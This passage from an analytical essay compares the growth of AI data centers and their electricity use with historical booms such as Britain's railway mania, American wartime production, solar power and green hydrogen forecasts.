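| 2005–2010 | 1.24× | 1.04× |
| 2010–2014 | 1.04× | 1.01× |
| 2014–2018 | 1.3× | 1.07× |
| 2018–2023 | 2.3× | 1.18× |
| 2023–2024 | 1.14× | 1.14× |
| 2024–2025 | 1.22× | 1.22× |
| 2025–2026 | 1.29× | 1.29× |

American data centers used about 60 terawatt-hours (60 billion kilowatt-hours) a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 in 2018 and 192 in 2024, when they used 4.7% of the country's electricity.

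Server shipments rose 15% a year from 2000 to 2005, and the number of working servers nearly doubled. Shipment growth then fell to 5% a year, partly because of the 2009 recession, and to 3% after 2010.

Many people missed the slowdown in data centers' electricity use. An earlier report to Congress had found that this use was doubling every five years, and according to Berkeley Lab, Arman Shehabi said in 2016 that people still commonly believed it was. Data centers used about 61 terawatt-hours in 2006. If that had doubled every five years, they would have used about 185 terawatt-hours in 2014, but they used between 60 and 70. This was a milder version of the mistake telecom companies made about internet traffic.

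Hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that run cloud services, grew faster than data centers overall and received nearly all the growth in server shipments after 2010. Shehabi and colleagues had no count of the servers at these sites, so in their 2016 model they assumed that the hyperscale share of all servers rose in a straight line from zero in 2005 to 40% in 2020. This fitted industry forecasts. On that assumption, the share doubled between 2010 and 2015. Together with slow growth in the total number of servers, this implies that the number at hyperscale sites grew a little under 1.2× a year.

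The climb after 2017 came instead from companies installing large numbers of servers with graphics chips for AI, which use far more power than ordinary servers. The total number of American servers also rose, from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, or 1.11× a year. Of the 2024 total, 4.2 million contained AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, spending on data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom.

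### Six times the work for 6% more electricity

The flat decade puzzled people because internet use was growing rapidly. In February 2020, Eric Masanet and four colleagues, including Shehabi, published an explanation in *Science*.

They worked from the bottom up. They estimated the number of servers, storage drives and network devices in the world's data centers, multiplied the number of each type by the electricity each device used, and added the electricity for cooling and other overheads. Few researchers attempt this because it takes a lot of data. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, contrast it with a quicker method, scaling up an old estimate in line with internet traffic or data center investment. That method had suggested that data centers' electricity use might have doubled since 2010.

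Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, summarizes what the team found instead:

| Worldwide | Growth from 2010 to 2018 |
| --- | --- |
| Storage capacity | 26× |
| Data center internet traffic | 11× |
| Compute instances | 6.5× |
| Physical servers | 1.3× |
| Electricity use | 1.06× |

A compute instance is a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The number of instances rose 550%, while electricity use rose only from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours, so electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year. Counting instances probably understates growth in computing, because faster processors let each instance do more.

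The level of electricity use is less certain than the table suggests. *How much energy do data centers use?*, a web page by a co-author of a review of 258 estimates, treats only two research groups' global models as credible. For 2020, one group estimates 196 terawatt-hours and the other 400. If the higher estimate is right, electricity use probably grew during the 2010s as well, unless the estimate for 2010 is too low by the same factor. The American figures also show a plateau, but they aren't independent evidence, because many of the same researchers produced them with the same method.

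### Which savings companies can't repeat

Two changes in the team's data explain most of the result. Each physical server ran five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010, so 1.3 times as many servers could do 6.5 times the work. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, fell by 25%. Multiplying 1.3 by 0.75 gives 0.98, so if the average server's power draw stayed about the same, as it did in the United States, these two changes alone would have kept electricity use flat.

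Fuller servers save electricity because an idle server still draws a lot of power. Roughly,

average power = maximum power × (idle share + (1 − idle share) × utilization)

where the idle share is the fraction of maximum power that the server draws when doing nothing, and utilization is how busy it is on average. Shehabi and colleagues assumed in 2016 that a typical server drew at most 330 watts, and that the worst servers of 2007 drew 67% of their maximum when idle. At 10% utilization, common in a company's own server room, such a server averages 232 watts. At 45%, typical of a hyperscale site, it averages 270. It does four and a half times the work for 16% more electricity.

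Software that lets many customers' programs share a machine made this possible, and more efficient hardware helped. Between 2010 and 2018, the electricity servers needed for a given amount of computing fell by a factor of four, and the electricity storage drives needed per terabyte fell by almost a factor of ten.

Small server rooms were also inefficient to cool. Estimates used by Shehabi and colleagues put half of American servers in closets and small rooms, where an office air conditioner might do the cooling. In 2014 a typical server room had a PUE of 2.5, meaning it used 1.5 watts on cooling and other overheads for every watt of computing. A hyperscale site had a PUE of 1.2. Moving a job from a mostly idle server in a small room to a busy one at a hyperscale site could therefore cut its electricity use to about one-eighth.

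Moving a company's computing from its own server room to the cloud saves energy only once, though. PUE can't fall below 1, so a site that has already reached 1.2 can save at most another 17% by lowering it. Smith and colleagues put the average PUE of American AI facilities at 1.145 in 2024, which leaves at most about 13% to save. A server that is already busy half the time can at most double its output. Processor design is the main source of savings that can continue for long. In 2020 Masanet's team thought known improvements could absorb one more doubling of demand for computing, and Masanet and Lei warned that growth in AI might then exceed what those improvements could offset.

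AI servers may also have spare capacity. Smith and colleagues assume that servers doing inference will be only 20% busy on average in 2030, compared with 80% for training. Companies install enough hardware to meet demand when most users are awake, so much of it sits idle at other times. If they are right, filling the quiet hours with work that can wait would raise AI output severalfold without new chips. But the 20% figure is based on the opinion of industry experts rather than measurements, and the recent rise in chip rental prices makes so much spare capacity seem unlikely.

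The 2010s are therefore a poor guide to how fast companies can build data centers. Companies could run 6.5 times as many instances on 1.3 times as many servers, so they had no reason to build as fast as they could. Growth since 2018 is better evidence, because the easy efficiency gains had mostly gone and demand for AI was strong.

### How a data center is built

A developer first looks for land near a high-voltage power line and a fiber route, then asks the local utility to connect the site. The utility studies whether its grid can carry the load. It may need to build a substation or strengthen lines many miles away before it can deliver full power. Meanwhile, the developer applies for permits for land use, construction and the exhaust from backup generators.

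Contractors then level the ground and put up a fairly simple shell. Most of the difficult work is inside. Transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the equipment can use, batteries and generators supply power when the grid fails, and pumps or fans carry heat away. Finally, technicians install the servers, connect them and test everything together.

Epoch AI found from satellite images and permits that the largest AI sites have gone from empty land to working computers in less than two years. In that time, developers have to get permits, put up the building shell, and install power equipment and chips, so they overlap these steps and order transformers long before the site is ready for them. Chips take about 16 weeks to make and ship, so they needn't cause much delay if the manufacturer has capacity.

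The grid connection is harder to speed up, because the developer doesn't control it. A utility may need new power sources before it can serve a new data center, and connecting a large one to the grid can take more than five years. Other customers also want more power, and Smith and colleagues calculate from grid planners' forecasts that data centers will account for only a third of growth in American electricity use between 2024 and 2030.

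Waiting for power is expensive for an AI company. At about $37,000 each, 100,000 Blackwell chips cost $3.7 billion. If they lose their value evenly over three years, leaving them in a warehouse for six months wastes about $600 million. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that some American developers are generating their own power from natural gas to avoid such delays. The International Energy Agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity at data centers worldwide by 2030.

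### Colossus, Abilene and the ordinary cloud site

In 2020, Masanet and Lei wrote that the world's largest data centers needed more than 100 megawatts. The biggest AI sites of 2026 need several times that, largely because their servers draw more power. An ordinary server of the 2010s drew at most about 330 watts, while Smith and colleagues estimate that a server with eight graphics chips averages more than 4,000 watts in 2026, including idle hours.

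AI computing is also far more concentrated than cloud computing. Epoch AI estimates that 86 sites hold about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Cloud companies spread out their sites partly to be close to customers, so that web pages load quickly. Training an AI model requires thousands of chips to work closely together, which favors putting them in one place.

Epoch AI has also tracked the growth of individual sites over time, including xAI's Colossus 1 and 2 and Oracle's Stargate Abilene in Texas, which serves OpenAI.

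| Site | Date | Computing power, H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| | February 2025 | 200,000 |
| | July 2025 | 280,000 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 0 |
| | October 2025 | 280,000 |
| | April 2026 | 560,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | June 2025 | 0 |
| | September 2025 | 130,000 |
| | December 2025 | 250,000 |
| | May 2026 | 510,000 |
| | November 2026 (projected) | 1,000,000 |

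xAI saved time on Colossus 1 by moving into a former appliance factory, so it didn't have to wait for a shell. Abilene started from bare land, but it opened in stages and quadrupled its computing power in eight months. Opening in stages lets the first chips earn money while contractors work on the rest. It also means that "under two years" describes the time to the first working chips, and a full site takes longer. Epoch AI's record of Meta's Hyperion site, for instance, starts in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the site still to have no computing power at the start of December 2026, and to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

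Since mid-2024, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3× a year, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates imply that computing per watt improved about 1.4× a year, the same rate as for chips sold across the industry.

### How much electricity by 2030?

Smith and colleagues expect American data centers to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. The central estimate is 3.4 times the 2024 figure, which means growth of about 22% a year. If data centers use half of their connected capacity on average, as the researchers assume, they will need 148 gigawatts of grid connections, and utilities will have to add 17.4 gigawatts a year.

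The forecast is steep, but it assumes only modest growth in AI chip shipments, from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, or 1.18× a year, although newer chips also draw more power. Electricity use grows by about 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, 68 in 2026, and an average of 87 a year after that, so yearly additions almost stop growing after 2026. The chip forecasts come from a market research firm and are much less reliable beyond the two years or so for which customers have placed orders.

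The IEA projected in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, published on November 19, 2026, that data centers worldwide could double their electricity use by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) puts the 2030 total at 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so this is growth of about 1.16× a year.

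In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centers would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published earlier in 2026, raised that only slightly, to 950. This projection is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley forecast, because if the United States uses 649 of the 1,000 terawatt-hours, data center electricity use in the rest of the world can grow only about 1.07× a year. Part of the gap may arise because the IEA allows for shortages and slow connections, whereas Smith and colleagues leave out limits on supply chains and grid power.

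Neither forecast is compatible with the power demand of AI hardware doubling every year. The chips sold in 2025 need about 15 gigawatts of power. At 50% average use, they consume about 66 terawatt-hours a year. That is plausible, because data centers' total use grew 17% in 2025, or about 70 terawatt-hours, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. If yearly additions kept doubling, chips sold in 2026 would add about 130 terawatt-hours and those sold in 2027 about 260. By the spring of 2028, the growth in AI's consumption alone would equal the whole increase that the IEA expects by 2030.

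The IEA's projection implies that AI's electricity use will grow by an average of about 77 terawatt-hours a year, barely more than the 2025 chips need. That looks too low for the next year or two, given that TSMC is nearly doubling its packaging capacity in 2026. The projection would come true only if chip purchases leveled off soon or many chips sat idle until power was available.

### Projects waiting for a connection

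The IEA expects delayed grid connections to be among the limits on growth, along with shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, according to Asianet Newsable. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* explains that the number of proposed projects is part of the problem, because planners and utilities have to process them all. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centers, are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

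In some of the main markets, planned data centers exceed what the grid can support, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the IEA's November outlook that describes grids as close to their limits. The gap is large in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, among other places, and the IEA doesn't expect all of those projects to go ahead. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand.

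The British total is unrealistic. The IEA's projected growth of 515 terawatt-hours by 2030 would require about 118 gigawatts of new connections worldwide, if they were used at 50% of capacity on average. Britain's proposals alone would take up more than two-fifths of that.

Many proposals were never firm plans. A developer who doesn't know which utility can supply power soonest has good reason to apply to several, and forecasters who add up the applications then count the same data center more than once. In 2024, Shehabi and colleagues counted equipment partly to avoid overestimates from projects that hadn't yet picked a power provider. TSMC discounts its customers' forecasts for a similar reason.

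The length of the queue is therefore a poor guide to how much will be built, but the queue still delays the serious projects in it. The IEA thinks that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let grids accept up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the near term. Under a flexible connection, a data center might agree to draw less from the grid during the few hours a year when demand peaks, and run on batteries or generators instead. The utility can then connect it without first building enough lines and power stations to supply it fully during those hours. Eco-Business reports that data centers could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which would help them make such agreements.

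Local opposition is harder to solve with engineering. In February 2026, residents of Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, protested against the sites' water use. People elsewhere have objected to higher electricity prices and the loss of land.

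## Railways, wartime factories and solar panels: three extreme cases

Few industries can double their yearly output more than a couple of times in a row. Railways, wartime factories and solar panels show how far an industry can expand in exceptional conditions. In the 1840s, British investors put a larger share of national output into railways than American companies now put into AI. During the Second World War, American factories raised production at a speed that peacetime industries have rarely matched. Solar panel makers have grown quickly for more than two decades.

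### Britain's railway mania

A British company that wanted to build a railway needed an act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. It then raised money from private investors and spent several years building. Good harvests and low interest rates in 1843 and 1844 left people with savings to invest, and existing lines were paying steady dividends. By the November 1845 deadline for the next session of Parliament, promoters had submitted about 800 proposals.

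The spending and mileage figures below come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). The authorized miles come from *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database.

| Year | Miles authorized | Investment, £ million | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
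| 1843 | 90 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 1.05× |
| 1844 | 810 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 1.05× |
| 1845 | 2,816 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 1.14× |
| 1846 | 4,540 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 1.24× |
| 1847 | 1,295 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 1.30× |
| 1848 | 373 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 1.35× |
| 1849 | 16 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 1.13× |
| 1850 | 7 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 1.10× |

Railway spending grew almost ninefold between 1844 and 1847, or 2.1× a year. In 1847 it equaled about three-quarters of the national government's tax revenue. Some of the money went to landowners, so construction accounted for less than the full 7.3% of GDP spent on railways.

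The rail network never grew faster than 1.35× a year during the mania, because it already had 2,000 miles of line. The mileage added each year grew much faster, from 104 miles in 1844 to 1,400 in 1848, or about 1.9× a year. The amount of AI hardware added each year, measured in watts, has recently grown at a similar rate. But railway additions started from a slump, and they fell by half in 1849.

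Authorizations peaked in 1846, spending in 1847 and openings in 1848. Investors had lost their enthusiasm by the time most of the new track opened. Share prices fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849 (Odlyzko, 2012, *The Railway Mania*). Companies kept building because they had already spent so much that finishing a line and earning a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

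The returns were small because promoters had underestimated costs and overestimated revenue. They had promised that a mile of line would cost about £20,000 and bring in about £2,000 a year. Actual costs were mostly 50% to 100% higher, and most new lines brought in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year. Investors therefore expected yearly revenue equal to 10% of construction costs but got between 2.5% and 5%, before paying for staff and fuel.

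In an earlier boom, the network grew tenfold between 1833 and 1843, or 1.26× a year, and spending peaked at 2.0% of GDP in 1839. Those lines also cost far more than planned and looked like poor investments for several years. But by the mid-1840s many were paying good dividends, which made skeptics less credible and gave investors some reason to ignore their warnings against building more.

### How many authorized lines did companies build?

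Parliament authorized about 9,800 miles of railway between 1844 and 1848. The network grew by about 5,300 miles between the end of 1843 and the end of 1852, so companies had built roughly 54% of the authorized mileage by then. The plan failure rate, the share of announced capacity that is never built, was therefore at most about 46%.

Odlyzko writes that companies had built about 60% of "almost 12,000 miles" of railway by 1852. The 12,000-mile total seems to include the 2,000 miles already open in 1843, because 60% of it is 7,200 miles, nearly the length of the whole network in 1852.

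Companies built some of the missing lines later, and the network grew by 3,100 miles between 1852 and 1860. Even if all those miles came from the mania's plans, about 15% of the authorized mileage would still have been unbuilt in 1860. A common estimate, that companies never built about a third of it, falls between these limits.

Many companies wanted to abandon their plans. The Irish Statute Book's *Abandonment of Railways Act, 1850* set out how a company could apply to give up a line that Parliament had authorized. Its directors could call a shareholders' meeting to decide, and a group of at least five shareholders with a twentieth of the stock could require them to call one.

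Railway companies needed surveys, lawyers and long hearings to obtain an act of Parliament, yet even an act was weak evidence that a company would build its line on time. Applying for a grid connection usually takes a data center developer less effort, so a larger share of those projects may well be late or never built.

### The American railroads

American railroad building took a smaller share of national output than the British mania did at its peak, but the building continued for decades. The network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 31,000 in 1860, or 1.13× a year. After the Civil War, it doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872, or 1.10× a year, according to Fortune (2026).

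That expansion depended heavily on borrowed money. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it couldn't sell enough railroad bonds, and a financial panic followed. By 1875 railroad companies were building less than a third as many miles a year as before the panic. Construction recovered, and in 1887 companies built nearly 13,000 miles, the most in any year. The network was so large by then that this added less than 10% to it.

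Fortune puts railroad construction at an average of about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives 2.4% for 1865 to 1890.

### AI spending as a share of national output

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total equaled 1.2% of American GDP in 2025, and forecasts for the five companies imply 2.4% in 2026. The table compares these figures with earlier booms. The averages for American booms come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, and the projection for 2025 to 2032 comes from the September draft.

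| Investment | Period | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British railways, peak year | 1847 | 7.3% |
| British railways, average | 1841–1850 | 3.4% |
| American railroads, average | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| American electrification, average | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways, average | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| American telecom and fiber, average | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| Five AI hyperscalers | 2025 | 1.2% |
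| Five AI hyperscalers, forecast | 2026 | 2.4% |
| American AI buildout, projected average | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The 2.4% figure for 2026 is probably too high for a fair comparison because, as Wachter and Wachter warn, it divides the companies' worldwide spending by one country's output. It also includes spending unrelated to AI. But it leaves out smaller data center companies and xAI, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

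Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4% of GDP for early 2026 covers only investment within the United States, so it is a better lower estimate. Spending has risen since then, so the share for the whole year is probably around 2%, a little below the average for American railroads.

Much of that money pays for work done abroad, such as making chips in Taiwan. American net imports of information technology rose by almost half a percent of GDP in two years, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Railway construction used mostly local labor, so spending the same share of GDP on it put more strain on a country's own workforce.

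AI spending has already passed the telecom boom's 2000 peak as a share of GDP. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts that peak at 1.2%, while Wachter and Wachter put it at about 1.5%. Slok reports that analysts expect hyperscalers to spend roughly 3% of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. American home building reached 6.6% of GDP in 2005, so the economy has recently supported a larger construction boom, though that boom, like the telecom one, ended badly.

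AI's share of GDP has also risen faster than the shares of most earlier booms. According to Vanguard, it gained about 1.1 percentage points in under four years. Railroads took about five years to gain 1.3 points, and telecom took between five and six years to gain 1.2.

### Three misleading percentages

Press coverage often greatly overstates the size of the railway booms. Wccftech, for instance, puts peak railroad spending at about 20% of American GDP. The number seems to come from a misreading of the analyst Paul Kedrosky. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Kedrosky estimates that AI data center spending, as a share of GDP, is about 20% of peak railroad spending. His figures were 1.2% of GDP for AI and 6% for railroads.

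The 6% figure is also uncertain, though Tunguz (2025) gives it as the railroad era's peak too. A William & Mary working paper, quoted by the forum user tripletao, attributes 4.31% of GDP to railroad investment between 1848 and 1854, but that seems to include the effects of investment in earlier years. American railroads may have reached 6% in a single year, but that is well over twice their average for the decades after the Civil War.

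Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* puts total British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 at about 40% of GDP. This figure is correct but easy to misread, because it compares ten years of spending with one year of output. Odlyzko's figures give a total of £180 million, about a third of an average year's GDP, or 3.4% of GDP a year.

The British railway peak of 7.3% of GDP is therefore the best-documented upper limit for private investment in a new network. The same share of American GDP in 2026 would be about $2.3 trillion, three times what the five hyperscalers plan to spend. If their spending kept growing 70% a year while GDP grew 3%, they would reach that share in a little over two years and then pass it.

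### American factories in the Second World War

In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called for the United States to develop the capacity to make 50,000 planes a year. American factories had built about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939. The figures below are rounded, and official counts differ slightly. Deadweight tons measure how much weight a ship can carry. The last column covers all merchant ships built for the government's Maritime Commission.

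| Year | Military aircraft | Growth factor | Liberty ships | Merchant ships, million deadweight tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | 2,100 | – | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 2.9× | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 3.2× | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 2.5× | 540 | 8.1 |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 1.8× | 1,200 | 19.2 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 1.1× | 700 | 16.3 |

Aircraft production grew 2.8× a year for three years, then slowed sharply. Over the full five years it grew 46-fold, or 2.1× a year. Counting planes understates growth toward the end because factories were switching to larger bombers. The total weight of airframes built still rose by almost half in 1944.

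Merchant shipbuilding grew about sevenfold in 1942. The Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, accounted for most of the increase. Each of the early ships took more than a million hours of labor, but by the end of 1943 shipyards needed about half a million. The first one took eight months from the start of construction to delivery, and within two years the average was about six weeks.

That speed is very unusual. In *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) fitted S-curves to fast-growing technologies, including smartphones, internet hosts, French nuclear power and Chinese high-speed rail. Apart from COVID-19 vaccinations, which they excluded as an outlier, only American wartime production had early growth above 2× a year.

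### What made wartime growth possible

The government protected manufacturers from the risk of building too much. It paid for most of the new aircraft factories and leased them to the companies. Many contracts covered a company's costs plus a fixed fee, so the company wouldn't lose money if the war ended early. Gas-turbine makers and chipmakers have no such protection today.

The government also took resources away from civilians. Carmakers built more than three million cars in 1941, but the government made them stop civilian production in February 1942, and they built almost none in 1943. That freed their workers, engineers and suppliers for military work. Officials also decided which factories could have steel, copper and aluminum. AI companies have no such power over phone makers, though they can outbid them for memory.

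Even so, carmakers couldn't simply start making planes on their old assembly lines. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941. The factory finished its first complete bombers in late 1942 and didn't reach about one an hour until 1944. Even with wartime priority for workers and materials, it took three years to go from bare ground to full output, about as long as a chip factory takes today.

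Simple designs helped shipyards grow faster. The Liberty ship followed an older British design and used an outdated type of steam engine. Modern turbines were scarce and the navy needed them, but many more companies could make the old engines. Yards also welded hulls, which was easier to teach than riveting, and built large sections separately before joining them. The ships were slow, and some early hulls cracked, but the navy's planners cared more about how many ships they could get.

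AI companies are less able to make this kind of compromise. They can use older chip designs that don't require the newest factories, but those chips do less computing per watt, and data centers are already short of power.

Factories also needed machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. American machine tool sales rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, or almost 1.9× a year. Machine tools had roughly the same role that EUV machines have in chipmaking. ASML plans to increase the number of EUV machines in use by only 1.2× a year.

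Finally, the country had a lot of unused labor. About 15% of American workers were unemployed in 1940, and shipyards increased their workforce roughly tenfold by late 1943. By then labor was scarce. Growth in aircraft production slowed after 1942 as manufacturers used up the spare workers and factories. In 1944 the military started cutting orders because it had enough of many weapons, and demand collapsed after victory in 1945. Factories made fewer than 2,000 military aircraft in 1946.

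Defense spending took more than a third of American GDP in 1944, according to Tunguz. AI hardware has recently grown almost as fast as wartime aircraft production, with far less government help, but has taken only about 2% of GDP so far. Unless costs fall, each further doubling will take a much larger share of the world's factories, power and money.

### Solar panels since 2000

Solar panels show how long fast growth can last when costs do fall. These are approximate worldwide additions of solar generating capacity, with their average yearly growth over the preceding ten years.

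| Year | Capacity added, gigawatts | Average growth factor over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 0.3 | – |
| 2005 | 1.4 | – |
| 2010 | 17 | 1.5× |
| 2015 | 47 | 1.4× |
| 2020 | 127 | 1.2× |
| 2022 | 190 | – |
| 2023 | 350 | – |
| 2024 | 450 | 1.3× |

(Totals differ between sources, partly because some count the power a panel can produce and others the power it can deliver to the grid.)

Annual solar additions grew fastest in the ten years to 2011, at almost 1.6× a year from a tiny base. They reached about 30 gigawatts in 2011, roughly 100 times the 2001 level. From 2010 to 2020 they grew only 1.2× a year on average. Odenweller and colleagues found that the worldwide installed capacity of wind and solar together grew 39% a year on average in the seven-year periods they examined between 1995 and 2010, and that solar grew faster than wind.

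European subsidies drove much of the early boom. Governments guaranteed solar owners a high price for their electricity, then cut the guarantees when they became too expensive. Spain installed more than 2.5 gigawatts in 2008 and almost nothing in 2009, after the government limited how much new capacity could qualify. Germany and Italy cut their subsidies a few years later, and annual installations worldwide stayed at about 30 gigawatts in 2012. China then became the main market, and growth resumed.

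### China's power buildout

China now installs more solar capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and it is also building other power plants.

| Year | Solar added in China, gigawatts | All power capacity added in China, gigawatts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 48 | 190 |
| 2021 | 55 | 180 |
| 2022 | 87 | 200 |
| 2023 | 217 | 370 |
| 2024 | 277 | 430 |
| 2025 | 315 | 540 |

China's solar additions grew 2.5× in 2023, but only 1.3× in 2024 and 1.1× in 2025. The 2023 jump came after panel prices fell and pandemic restrictions ended. Policy still strongly influences the timing of additions. Developers connected about 93 gigawatts in May 2025 alone, to beat a June deadline after which new projects lost their guaranteed prices. Monthly additions then fell steeply.

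A gigawatt of solar produces much less electricity than a gigawatt of gas or nuclear power, because panels produce nothing at night and less in cloudy weather. In China, a panel averages about 14% of its maximum output over the year. The 315 gigawatts China added in 2025 will therefore produce about as much electricity as 43 gigawatts of plants running nonstop. That is still almost three times the 15 gigawatts needed to run all the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025.

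China's total power capacity grew by about 16% in 2025, which is unusually fast for such a large system. This is slightly faster than the capacity of American power stations grew in the early twentieth century, when they were starting from almost nothing. The capacity China added that year equals more than a third of all US generating capacity. Slow growth in American power supply therefore partly results from rules, prices and past investment rather than a physical limit on building.

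### Why solar could keep growing

Solar panels are small, identical products that can be installed on a roof or across a desert. Manufacturers can expand by adding production lines, and each new line is a chance to improve the process. Between 2010 and 2024, the price of panels fell from about $2 a watt to around $0.10, while the capacity installed each year grew about 26-fold. Global spending on panels therefore rose by only about a third.

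The price of AI chips hasn't fallen in the same way. Based on Epoch AI's sales figures, buyers paid about $27 for each watt of AI chips in the first nine months of 2024 and about $25 a year later. For AI hardware, measured in watts, to keep doubling every year, spending must grow almost as fast or chips must become much cheaper per watt.

Solar manufacturers have also had shortages and gluts. Factories for polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, take longer to build than panel assembly lines. Polysilicon ran short and its price soared in the mid-2000s and again in 2021. Companies responded by building too many factories. By 2024 Chinese factories could make roughly twice as many panels as the world was installing. Prices fell below many manufacturers' costs, and several of the largest companies lost billions of dollars while customers were installing a record number of panels.

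## How energy researchers turn past growth into limits on a new technology

Climate plans often rely on technologies that barely exist yet, so energy researchers have had to estimate how fast they could grow. They usually base these estimates on how fast older industries grew. A study of hydrogen and a study of carbon capture show two ways of doing this, and enough time has passed to check some of the hydrogen forecasts.

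### Thousands of possible futures for green hydrogen

Companies make green hydrogen by using renewable electricity to split water in machines called electrolysers. It could replace fossil fuels in industries that are hard to run directly on electricity, such as steelmaking and shipping. In 2021 the world had about 0.6 gigawatts of electrolysers, measured by the electricity they can draw. Carbon Brief's *Can ‘green hydrogen’ grow fast enough for 1.5C?* (2023) compares this with solar capacity in 2000, which took 17 years to grow to 300 gigawatts. Companies had announced enough electrolysers to reach that level by 2030, in about half the time.

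Odenweller and colleagues calculated what would happen if electrolysers grew like wind and solar power instead. They used an S-curve with these inputs:

| | European Union | World |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting capacity in 2023, average | 0.92 gigawatts | 3.49 gigawatts |
| Starting capacity in 2023, minimum | 0.26 gigawatts | 1.02 gigawatts |
| Early growth rate, average | 50% a year | 39% a year |
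| Demand in 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 254 gigawatts |
| Demand in 2050 | 500 gigawatts | 3,600 gigawatts |

The study came out in 2022, so even the starting capacity was a forecast. The researchers assumed that companies would finish every project already under construction and, on average, 30% of those at the feasibility-study stage. They took the growth rates from wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010, and excluded any rate below 15% a year.

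Demand sets the ceiling of the curve. Wind and solar companies could sell into an electricity market that already existed, but hydrogen producers need new customers and new pipelines. The researchers therefore let the ceiling rise over time, in line with government targets, project announcements and climate scenarios. They also assumed that investors build for the demand they expect five years ahead. The formula is

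next year's capacity = C + b × C × (1 − C/D)

where C is this year's capacity, b is the early growth rate and D is the demand that investors expect. The researchers picked a starting capacity and a growth rate at random, ran the formula through to 2050, and repeated this 10,000 times.

The average inputs show why the 2030 targets were out of reach. At 39% growth a year, 3.49 gigawatts becomes about 35 gigawatts in seven years, a seventh of the 254 gigawatts expected. The EU would reach about 16 gigawatts, and only 0.2% of the runs reached its target of 100 gigawatts.

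The forecasts for later years are much less certain. In the middle half of the runs, world capacity in 2040 ranged from 246 to 1,121 gigawatts. By the mid-2040s most runs were either still far below demand or close to it, because an S-curve passes through its middle quickly. A government that planned for the average would probably have far too much hydrogen or far too little.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with growth rates averaging 126% a year, taken from American wartime factories, French nuclear power and other unusually fast-growing technologies. The EU's chance of reaching its 2030 target rose from 0.2% to 49%. In the median run, the biggest yearly additions came before 2035 both in the EU and worldwide, compared with around 2040 in the EU and 2045 worldwide in the first set of runs.

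That average is a poor guide to what a peacetime program could do. The wartime cases, the only ones above 100% a year, must have pulled it up a lot. If hydrogen grew as fast as nuclear power did in France, it would still fall short of the second run's average. The researchers describe this run as emergency deployment, with governments guaranteeing producers' income and coordinating suppliers, pipelines and customers.

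### Carbon capture: a different test for each phase

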